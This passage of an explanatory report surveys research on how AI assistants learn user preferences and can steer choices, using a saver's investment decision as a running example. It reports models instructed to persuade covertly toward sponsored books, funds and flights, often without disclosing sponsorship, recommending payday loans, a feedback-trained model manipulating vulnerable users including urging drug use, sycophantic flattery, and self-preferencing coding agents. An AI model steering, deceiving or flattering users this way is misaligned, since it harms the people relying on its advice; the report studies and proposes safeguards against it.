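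Preferences in old conversations can also be out of date. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Life events occasionally changed a user's preferences, and the user mentioned the event without stating the new preference. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to want direct answers. Language models then chose which of five replies best suited each user.

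The most accurate of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time. When a preference had changed, all 25 chose the reply that fit the old preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong replies. The test included only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations, so low scores don't mean that the models learned nothing from them.

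Newer models had the same problem. On a set of 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Both were given the evidence but failed to infer from it what had changed for the user. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

Even so, an assistant shouldn't assume that a major event has changed what someone wants. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events came with a large change in at least two of the six preferences the person had linked to them. The direction of a change can also be hard to guess, so the assistant would do better to ask. If the saver mentions that she is expecting a baby,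 she may want fewer stocks because her budget will be tight, or more because she is now saving for the child's education.

### Can users see and correct the profile?

Users can correct part of what an assistant has stored about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their chat histories. Users could review, change and delete these memories, but had explicitly requested only 4% of them. The memories were fairly accurate, with about 84% directly grounded in what the user had said. But even an accurate memory can mislead. If the saver wrote during a boom that crashes don't bother her, a memory of that would be a poor guide to how she would feel during a crash.

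About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as desires, beliefs or emotions. A user who never opens the list of memories won't know if the assistant has recorded a passing worry as a lasting trait.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these memories from inferences, which are conclusions that go beyond what the user said. "Sold a stock fund in March" is a memory, and "nervous investor" is an inference. Users can often read their stored memories but rarely see the inferences. The researchers built a tool that drew inferences from people's ChatGPT histories and showed the results to 18 regular users. They judged 215 inferences and were more often curious than upset, but most found at least one that made them uncomfortable, sometimes because it misrepresented them. Some wanted to correct or remove the wrong inferences,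 while others mainly wanted to control who could use the accurate ones.

The study shows that people can recognize at least some mistaken inferences when they see them. An inference about risk tolerance may be harder to check than one about a job or an illness, because the saver may not know the right answer herself. The tool also linked each inference to the messages behind it. With a similar link, she could explain that she sold the fund to pay her rent, even if she couldn't say how much risk she wants.

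Memory systems are becoming more complex than lists of saved facts. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of "Dreaming", a background process that learns from many conversations and combines them into ChatGPT's memory. The more conversations an entry draws on, the harder it is for a user to tell where it came from.

An assistant could even do without a written profile. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) looked at how a model's internal calculations change when a user asks it to revise an answer, for example to make it shorter. They averaged these changes over many conversations and added the result to the model's calculations when it answered new questions. In tests with 40 simulated users, another model judged that the adjusted answers suited the users better. The method has so far dealt with the style and content of answers rather than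 investment preferences. It stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, which users could not read or correct.

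## How far can a conversational assistant steer a choice, and do people notice?

An assistant that has learned what a user likes can use that knowledge to help her choose or to sell her something. When researchers told language models to promote a product, the models changed what many people chose, and most people didn't notice. It is less clear what models do when a company only hints that it wants a sale, and there is little evidence about the assistants people actually use.

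### An assistant that sells books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

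One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. People in the other four groups talked to one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235b. In one of these four groups, the chat showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of those three groups also got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and in another the model was also told to hide what it was doing.

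| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

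Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference by itself, but persuasion raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 34 percentage points. If persuasion discouraged nobody from choosing those books, it changed the choice of nearly half of the people who would otherwise have picked something else. The five models were about equally persuasive, but the study tested each on only about 80 people per group, so it could have missed moderate differences between them.

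The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the labels may help somewhat, but they didn't come close to cancelling the effect of the persuasion.

Most people who failed to identify the sponsored books hadn't noticed any bias. When the model persuaded openly, 80% of the books named by people who noticed bias were in fact sponsored. In the search group, the figure was only 24%, little better than guessing.

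The score for the labelled chat is surprisingly low, given that the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias, in which case more than 35% knew which books were sponsored.

The models rarely made claims that were plainly false. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about the others, and they much more often linked it to the reader's tastes. But the techniques most closely associated with success made the other books less attractive, either by adding caveats or by describing them so flatly that readers had no reason to want them. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own techniques and some readers may have been easier to persuade anyway. An assistant could steer the saver in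 the same way, without saying anything false, by giving a stock fund two warm paragraphs and a bond fund one dull line.

### Did people want the books?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. In the openly persuaded group, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% of the search group, and none of the differences between the five groups was statistically significant. These results give no sign that the models had only worn people down, which should have made the people they persuaded more likely to take the money. People in every group were also about equally confident that their book suited them.

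The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3 points in the neutral chat and by 1 point in the search group. Most people had already taken the dollar, so a 5-point drop is a larger share of those who had kept the book. In the openly persuaded group, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book (about one in six) now gave it up, while five people switched the other way.

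Salvi and colleagues think the models created "genuine conviction". On this reading, people heard about a book, came to want it, and mostly still wanted it after learning why they had heard about it. But they may instead have been defending a choice they had already made. In the choice blindness experiments, people defended photographs they had never picked, so sticking with a book is weak evidence that someone wanted it.

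The fall after the explanation doesn't settle this either, because it was just as large among people who had seen the labels and could already have known which books were sponsored. They may have been reacting to hearing the study described as manipulation rather than reconsidering the book.

The cash offer also compares the book with a dollar, not with the book a person would have chosen without the persuasion. The sponsored book was picked at random from several that matched the person's request, so it was probably about as good as the others and the person lost little by switching. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) therefore interprets the result only as the absence of a significant decline in one measured outcome. The stakes were also low, since about two-thirds of people preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

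Researchers can measure the harm more directly if each decision has a right answer. *The Illusion of Choice* describes an experiment that used invented decisions of this kind. The researchers planted misleading sources and told a language model to reframe the evidence. Accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points among people who used the model, and by up to 28 points among AI agents that decided on someone's behalf. This manipulation is more aggressive than a sales pitch, but the experiment shows that people can follow a corrupted assistant to a clearly worse decision.

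### Steering an investment

The experiment closest to the saver's problem is by Akbulut and colleagues, who tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with separate studies of public policy, health and finance. In the finance study, 3,309 people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a stable fund and a risky one. Most then discussed the decision with the model for at least five exchanges and divided the money again.

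In both conditions, the model's hidden goal was to get the person to put more into one of the two funds. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they told it not to deceive people or make things up. A control group instead read information cards that also favoured one fund.

| Finance result | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
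|---|---|---|---|
| Moved most of the money to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Moved much further towards the fund they already preferred | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Staked some of a small bonus on their plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |

The first row covers people who initially preferred the fund that the model or cards presented arguments against. The second row covers everyone else and counts those who moved at least half of their remaining money into the promoted fund.

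The researchers gave the model a goal of favouring either safety or risk, regardless of who the person was, so the changes can't simply reflect people discovering which fund suited them. Many people seem to have held their split between the two funds loosely enough for a short conversation to move it either way.

Participants didn't seem to suspect much. In both conditions, they gave the model an average of about 3.8 out of 5 for making it a priority to help them reach the best decision. They rated it somewhat lower for being balanced, at about 3.5.

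The cards were also one-sided, so the table shows how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not how many people would have changed their minds without any persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model got people more involved in the technical details, so some of the difference may come from learning.

The model had less effect in the health study, where people chose between two invented food supplements. Among those who started on the opposing side, 55% switched after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, 46% after reading the cards, and 41% after talking to the model without those instructions. The effect was smaller partly because the health cards, which looked like user reviews, were more persuasive than the finance cards. Participants also found the model repetitive and less helpful on health. Results also differed between countries, particularly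 between India and the other two, so testing an assistant on British voters will reveal little about how it might influence Indian investors.

### More manipulation, little more success

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative techniques in the conversations about public policy. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. But among people who started on the opposing side, about 49% changed their position after talking to the model with those instructions and 46% after talking to the model without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

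People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it blamed a group of outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information.

People may recognise a guilt trip and resist it. The model may also start using fear and guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make these techniques look less effective than they are. Measurement error could weaken the correlations too. The model used to detect the techniques was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with human judges on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult.

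Ordinary arguments may account for most of an assistant's influence. Akbulut and colleagues cite Hackenburg and colleagues' large experiments on political persuasion, in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or how well it tailored its arguments. If that holds for investments, an auditor who searches for appeals to guilt will miss an assistant that steers people with accurate facts about only one of the funds. In the finance study, however, manipulation did significantly increase the share of people who moved further towards a fund they already preferred.

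### Does it help to know the user?

Researchers disagree about whether a model becomes more persuasive when it has information about the person. In a 2024 study, Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. In an earlier experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and others, GPT-4 reliably out-argued human debaters only when it had facts such as its opponent's age and politics. But Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects from personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues think the results may differ partly because the studies define personalisation differently.

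This explanation is plausible. A model can fit its message to personality test results, facts in a stored profile, or what the person has just said, and it does the last in any conversation. If the saver mentions that she worries about retirement, the assistant can build its case on that without a profile, so adding one may not help much more. A profile could make a larger difference in a single advertisement, which has no conversation to draw on.

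In the bookshop experiment, models succeeded about 12 percentage points more often when they tried to connect sponsored books to the reader's tastes, but again the researchers didn't control when the models did this. None of these studies gave a model years of someone's emails and account records, so they provide little evidence about how persuasive a personal agent could be.

### A hint from the company

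In these experiments, the researchers told the models to pursue a given goal. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used milder instructions in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant and encouraged them to favour certain airlines, but left the decision to them. The user wanted a flight, and the sponsored option cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

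To see what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted a model that can be written like this:

**log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = starting lean − β × extra cost / user's wealth + γ × commission**

The log-odds are zero when a model is equally likely to recommend either flight, and rise as it becomes more likely to recommend the sponsored one. β measures how much the cost to the user affects the recommendation, and γ how much the company's earnings affect it. Most models started with a strong lean towards the sponsored flight. They generally recommended it less when it would take more of the user's money, but they didn't consistently recommend it more when the commission rose from 1% to 20%. Their recommendations seem to have depended more on the hint than on a calculation of the company's profit.

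In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. None gave false information about prices or flight times, but when they mentioned the alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that Wu and colleagues' result shows only that models follow instructions. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one, and that a richer traveller might gladly pay more for a better airline. But Wu and colleagues chose the sponsored airlines at random, which weakens this second point. A richer traveller may mind the extra cost less, but there is no reason to expect a randomly chosen airline to be better on average.

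Instructions explain only part of the models' behaviour. A company that asks its assistant to favour a sponsor can expect it to do so, and the 83% doesn't measure what Grok does for its ordinary users. But models given the same instructions behaved very differently. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many became more helpful, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often.

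The most worrying test concerned payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote certain lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Such a loan would rarely meet that condition. Yet nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Obedience does not easily explain this, since a model that followed its instructions carefully would usually not have recommended the lenders.

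Users may be able to protect themselves from the milder cases. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a replication with twelve models in which a short request from the user, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed the sponsored recommendations from every model, except those for harmful products. But the request only helps users who know they need it, and most of the people in the bookshop noticed nothing.

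An assistant's advice may also depend on whom it works for. In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied whom a shopping agent acted for and described its bias towards sponsors as "role-induced". If the role does cause the bias, the saver may get different advice from her own agent than from her broker's, even if both run on the same model.

### Leans that nobody asked for

A model can also learn to steer users during training, without any prompting from a company. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models learned to tell users what pleased them. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of users were open to such manipulation,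 the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely have shown the problem.

The users weren't real, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. But something similar, though much milder, soon happened in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that limited flattery. An assistant trained this way could harm the saver even if it had nothing to sell. If she feels bold after a good year in the market, it may agree that she is a bold investor because people like to hear such things.

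An assistant can influence users without arguing with them. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side when suggesting how to continue their sentences. People who used it were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar effects on issues such as the death penalty, even when the researchers warned people about the bias.

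The researchers chose these leans, but models also have their own. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that various models repeatedly put AI-related options at the top when people ask for advice in different areas. AI may sometimes be a good answer, so a high ranking doesn't prove bias. But if the saver asks several assistants which industry to invest in and they all say AI, their agreement may reflect a shared lean rather than independent judgement.

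### What products do

The best evidence of bias in current products comes from tools for programmers. *The Quiet Bundling* reports tests of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, on tasks where they could choose which company's AI software to build on. Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the researchers told the agents that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude didn't.

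Each model may favor its own maker's software simply because its training data covered that software best. This still counts as steering, even if nobody intended it. A bank's assistant could come to favor the bank's own funds in the same way if most of its training examples featured them.

Advertising gives companies a more direct reason to steer. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI has started putting advertisements in ChatGPT. When it announced them in January 2026, the company said it would label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. If it keeps to this, the bookshop results suggest that the effect on users' choices may be modest, because sponsored books gained little from a better position alone. The large effects came when the promotion was part of the conversation.

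Outsiders would find it hard to tell if a company crossed that line. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling a model to work advertisements into its answers lowered its scores on some standard tests by only about 2%, so an assistant that had started advertising would look almost as capable as before.

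## How can an assistant ask without steering?

No question is perfectly neutral, but an assistant can avoid pushing every user in the same direction. It can describe gains and losses together, vary the order of its questions and let users settle contradictions in their own answers. It can also recommend a portfolio that would suit the saver fairly well across the range of risk tolerance she might have. Most of these practices take little effort, but the evidence for them is largely indirect because few researchers have tested them on people investing their own money.

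### Asking

Instead of asking about either a $20,000 loss or a richer retirement, the assistant could offer the saver a choice that includes both the loss and the gain. With the market figures used earlier, two portfolios for her $100,000 compare like this with leaving the money at the safe rate:

| Share in stocks | Average year | About one year in six |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2,000 more | At least $5,200 less |
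| 70% | $3,500 more | At least $9,100 less |

She can see how much more she could lose in exchange for the extra return without knowing what volatility means. But the table takes more effort to read than a yes-or-no question, and it still frames the choice. If the last column described about one year in 44, the losses would be $12,400 and $21,700, and she might well choose differently.

The writing tool that Mallavarapu and Gu tested also presents both sides. Each slider starts in a neutral position and comes with sample text from both ends. The 16 writers found the sliders less demanding and less frustrating than typing instructions, and felt about as successful with them. The system still decides which sliders to show, so users can also add their own. An investment assistant that asks only about risk and return should likewise ask the investor what else matters to her, since she may care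 about fees or about getting her money out quickly.

The Chinese robo-adviser's clients scored higher when they saw the bold answers first. Choosing the order at random for each client would stop the service from pushing its clients as a group towards caution or risk, but each client would still see only one order, which could make her own score too high or too low. For the one or two questions that matter most, the assistant could ask again with the answers in the other order and average her two responses. It should leave some time between them, or she may repeat her first response.

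Using more than one kind of measure helps only if the assistant doesn't blindly average the results. Lottery tasks are so noisy that adding one to a good questionnaire could make the estimate worse. A better combination might be a general question about willingness to take risks, the choice in the table, and a question about something she did, such as why she sold her stock fund in the crash. If her answers conflict, the assistant can ask her about the difference.

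The assistant can then show the user where her answers conflict. GUIDE, Tiwari and colleagues' portfolio system, looks for portfolios that rank highly for a user but break a rule she has stated, and can ask her about the conflict. For example, she might have said that she never wants to lose more than 10% in a year, but repeatedly preferred portfolios that could lose more. The assistant should quote both answers and ask which one to use, without suggesting that either is wrong. It should also let her reply "neither" or "I don't know". A clarifying question worked well with the scripted client in Bakshi and colleagues' test, but real people may pick whichever answer ends the conversation soonest, and too many of these questions would annoy them.

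Asking again later protects her from a decision made in an unusual mood or straight after a persuasive conversation. Before a large purchase, the assistant could wait a week and repeat the main question without showing her first answer. With half of her savings going into stocks, the wait would cost her about $50 in expected return, which is small for a check on a $50,000 decision. But a matching second answer doesn't prove that the first was free of influence, especially if she has been talking to the same assistant all week.

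### Showing instead of asking

People may answer questions about risk badly because they have never experienced the risks. A simulator lets them draw possible returns one after another before they choose. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley proposed such a "risk tool" for investors in 2013. Participants drew returns and watched them build up on a graph. They felt better informed, thought the investment less risky and put more money into it than people who had only read a description.

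*Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015) looked for the same change within individuals. Students in Zurich read about a stock index and chose one of five products. One was risk-free, three limited losses by giving up part of the gains, and the last was the index itself. The students then drew 130 simulated yearly returns and chose again. Of the 105 students in the main experiment, 35% moved to a riskier product and 16% to a safer one.

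The students' understanding mostly improved too. The index had a 23% chance of losing money in a year. The median student put this at 35% after reading the description and at 25% after the first 30 draws. But the same draws lowered the median estimate of the chance of losing more than 20% from 10% to 5%, when the true figure was 9.4%. The average error on that question still shrank, because fewer students made wild guesses. The median estimate of the average return also rose, from the correct 8.2% to 9.0%. Some of the students' greater willingness to take risk may therefore have come from underestimating the chance of large losses and overestimating returns.

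The order of presentation doesn't seem to explain the result. When 117 other students used the simulator first and read the description second, their later choices showed no clear shift towards risk or caution. Another 80 saw a detailed bar chart of the returns before using the simulator, and 38% of them still moved to riskier products, while 11% moved to safer ones.

The effect may not last. In *Do Risk Simulations Lead to Persistently Better Investment Decisions?* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2016), 551 German adults made a first investment after seeing either a description or one of two simulations. Those who read the description put 44% into the risky asset, while those who used a simulator like the original risk tool put in 52%. Participants then made one decision a day, each representing half a year. By the seventh decision, the description group had risen to 52% and the simulator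 group to 55%, a difference that could easily be chance. The journal version, *How persistent are the effects of experience sampling on investor behavior?* (2019), also reports no persistent difference in risk-taking.

People may have learned from the simulator in a few minutes what the others learned from investing. If so, their preferences would meet the standard of matching what would have developed without the system. In an interview published by the University of Zurich, one of the researchers defends such a shortcut on practical grounds, because investors can lose a lot of money before they discover their own risk tolerance. However, the simulated market usually rose, so the description group may have become bolder because they were making money.

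The largest later test found almost no effect. Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024), in *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, ran four online studies with 3,804 people in Britain, who divided money between a stock and a safe deposit over 20 rounds. In the first study, people held 53% in the stock after using the risk tool and 51% after reading a description, and a group with no tool held about the same. The tool didn't make people feel better informed or more confident. Clearer instructions didn't change these results, nor did higher pay combined with a slider that no longer started at 50%.

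Lejarraga and colleagues couldn't find a convincing reason why their results differed from the earlier ones. Their participants knew they would make many decisions, which might matter, but even their first decisions showed no effect. Developers of assistants shouldn't count on a simulator to improve people's understanding, or assume that it will make them bolder.

In the second study, the stock had a 2% chance each round of a crash that typically wiped out 70% of its value, which made it a worse investment on average than the deposit. Yet among people who hadn't invested in the game before, those who used the risk tool held 56% in the stock, compared with 47% for those who read the description. Someone who draws 20 returns has a two-in-three chance of never seeing a crash. A simulator should therefore come with a plain statement of how bad a crash can be and how often to expect one.

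A simulator that corrects the saver's overestimate of the chance of a loss informs her, and there is nothing wrong with her buying more stocks as a result. But if a firm tried ten ways of explaining risk and kept the simulator because it sold the most stock funds, the firm would be steering its clients even if each of them understood the risks better than before, though that understanding would make the steering much less objectionable. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing between explanations based on how accurately people estimate the risks afterwards, not how much they invest.

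### Recommending from a range

The assistant may still know only that the saver's γ is between 2 and 4. It can then choose a portfolio that would fit reasonably well at either end of that range, which is better than picking one number and presenting the matching portfolio as hers.

To compare portfolios, it needs their certainty equivalents. A portfolio's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed return that she would find just as good as the uncertain return. In the portfolio model it is:

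**certainty equivalent = safe rate + share × premium − γ × share² × variance / 2**

Suppose her γ is really 4. With 39% in stocks, her best share, the reward is 1.93% a year and the penalty for risk is 0.96%, so the portfolio is worth a guaranteed 0.96% above the safe rate (the figures are rounded). With 77%, the reward and the penalty are both 3.86% and cancel out. The mistake costs her 0.96 percentage points a year, or about $960. The same calculation for each combination gives these losses:

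| Share in stocks | Yearly loss if γ is 2 | Yearly loss if γ is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0.48 points | None |
| 55% | 0.17 points | 0.17 points |
| 77% | None | 0.96 points |

A share of about 55% limits the worst loss to 0.17 points, or about $170 a year. If her γ is somewhere between 2 and 4, the loss is smaller still. The share that makes the two losses equal has a simple formula:

**share = premium / (variance × √(lowest γ × highest γ))**

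Here the square root is √8, or about 2.83, which gives 54.6%. If the assistant instead treated 2 and 4 as equally likely and minimized the average loss, it would recommend 51%, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters.

The range also helps the assistant decide when to stop asking. If another question showed that her γ was between 2 and 3, the worst loss would fall from about $170 to $65 a year, and if it showed that her γ was between 3 and 4, the worst loss would fall to about $23. Either improvement is probably worth a few minutes of her time, but a question that could only distinguish 3.2 from 3.4 would not be.

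There are two main objections to this method. First, a firm can still steer the saver by choosing the limits of the range instead of the estimate. If it started from a range of 1.5 to 3, the same formula would recommend 73% in stocks, and the calculation would look just as careful. The firm should therefore be able to justify its range with evidence about the saver and about the error in its questions. Second, the method accounts for uncertainty about the saver but not about markets. If stocks earn a premium of 3% instead of 5%, the recommended share drops from 55% to 33%.

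The assistant should apply her risk capacity separately, as a limit. If she can't afford to lose more than a small part of the money, 55% is too much whatever her γ is. Otherwise, the assistant can tell her that her answers fit anything from 39% to 77%, that it suggests 55% because this would be a fairly small mistake if the right figure were at either end of that range, and that she can choose another figure. Seeing the range will probably influence her choice, but it gives her a more accurate picture than a single confident number would, including how uncertain the assistant is.

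### Keeping sales out of the interview

A company can also divide the assistant into separate parts. One part interviews the saver and writes her profile, with no information about commissions or which funds the company wants to sell. Another part uses the profile to choose a portfolio, but can't reword the questions or edit the answers. In the travel experiment, a mild hint in the instructions made most models favour expensive flights, so keeping such hints away from the interviewer removes an obvious source of steering. Separating the parts looks more promising than disclosure alone, since labels did little to cancel the effect of persuasion in the bookshop experiment.

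An interviewer with no information about the available funds can't ask about the trade-offs between them, and might spend ten minutes on a preference that no fund can satisfy. Separating the interviewer from the recommender would also achieve little if the company trained both to increase sales, because the interviewer could learn which questions lead to purchases without any data on commissions.

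The saver should be able to inspect the profile that passes between the two parts. Each entry could include the exact question, her answer, the date, and whether she stated the preference or the assistant inferred it. GUIDE already logs every response. With its recommendation, it also provides the second-best portfolio and a measure of confidence based on the gap between the top two. Users can tell from a small gap that the decision was close.

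Recording questions along with answers can make an assistant easier to check and better at its job. Montazeralghaem and colleagues found that it helped their model avoid repeating itself and improved its performance. For the saver, the record would show that she said "yes" to more risk in response to a question about retirement that didn't mention losses. The main danger is that she may accept a profile because it is well written, so the assistant should let her describe herself before it shows her its own conclusion.

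### Training without a reward for changing people

These measures are weak if training rewards the assistant for making users easier to please or to sell to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove that reward. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's preferences are a good example. Their method scores an action like this:

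**score = the reward the action would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action**

The system can still earn reward by responding to a person's preferences, but it gets no credit for reward that comes from changing them. Take the finance app for which one alarming story raised the saver's chance of clicking on the next from 30% to 70%, while calm explainers stayed at 40%. Suppose the default is that her mood stays as it is:

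| Articles shown | Ordinary score | Score with her mood held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two explainers | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Two alarming stories | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

Under the new score, making her anxious no longer pays, so the app shows the explainers.

The developer has to decide what would have happened by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest freezing the person's current preferences, assuming some natural drift, or simulating what would have happened under a system the developer trusts. They consider the last option the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the person.

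A system trained this way can still adapt when a person changes for other reasons. In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. Someone is standing on the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into a river to get past. The new objective removes the reward for pushing, so the agent takes the long way round. If the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent uses the short path. Likewise, if the saver became bolder through her own reading, an assistant could adapt, which an objective tied permanently to her initial preferences would not allow. But the ice-cream agent also takes the short path after pushing the person in by accident, and an assistant that had accidentally made the saver bolder would go on to serve her new preferences.

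They also tested the method in the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three defaults slowed the change in users' interests compared with ordinary training. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. The remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, eventually led to more change in users' interests.

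Simulated users' interests still drifted under the new objective, because they came to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. A system can therefore influence users even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. If the saver found alarming stories more tempting than explainers from the start, the app would still show her the alarming stories, and she would become anxious as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only when unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

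Applying it to a conversational assistant would be much harder. The developer would need to measure the user's preferences and estimate how they would have developed otherwise. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. It seems reasonable to reward an assistant for teaching the saver how often stocks lose money, but not for changing how much she minds losing money. The simulator experiments suggest that the two are hard to separate in practice, since people who revised their estimates of the risk often changed how much risk they took.

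### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in a document called the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In a later version, OpenAI takes a less absolute position, saying that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

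OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes two further commitments about the company's own conduct. OpenAI says that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (instructions that come with a conversation) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It also says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

These are good rules, and they cover the most obvious way a company could use its assistant to sell things. But they are mostly about what OpenAI intends, and an assistant can learn to steer users without anyone intending it, as GPT-4o apparently did when it learned to flatter them. The promise about system messages also covers only OpenAI's own products. A bank that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model writes its own instructions, and most of the Model Spec's guidelines are defaults that developers can override.

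### Does neutrality mean withholding advice?

Many people would find a strictly neutral assistant useless if it only asked balanced questions, listed the options and refused to recommend anything. The saver came because she didn't know what percentage in stocks was sensible, and a list of portfolios from 0% to 100% in stocks doesn't help her decide.

Refusing to advise her can also cost her money. If she then leaves the $100,000 in the bank, she loses the equivalent of about $960 a year in the portfolio model with a γ of 4, or about $1,930 with a γ of 2. The 55% recommendation costs her at most $170. An assistant that says nothing to avoid influencing her could therefore do her more harm than one that makes a rough guess, provided that she can afford the possible losses.

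The objection is weaker if the assistant keeps its questions separate from its advice. While finding out what she wants, it should try not to favour any answer. Once it has an estimate, it can recommend a portfolio, clearly label it as a recommendation, and give the reasons for it along with the best reason against it. Similarly, a doctor can ask about symptoms without suggesting a diagnosis and then recommend a treatment.

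An investor who knows that she panics in a market crash might also want more than a recommendation. She might ask the assistant to argue with her if she ever tries to sell. It would then be pushing her, but towards an outcome she chose in advance for her own reasons. The assistant should record the request in her own words and let her cancel it. Before arguing, it should check whether she needs the money for something else.

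## How could steering be detected?

An assistant may still steer people even if its company promises to follow all of these practices. Reading its conversations will reveal false claims and attempts to make users feel guilty, but an assistant can also steer a user with an honest question that she answers truthfully, and that conversation will look reasonable. Comparing what people choose under different conditions works better. Such comparisons can show that an assistant changes people's choices on average, but rarely that it changed a particular person's choice.

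### A conversation with nothing wrong in it

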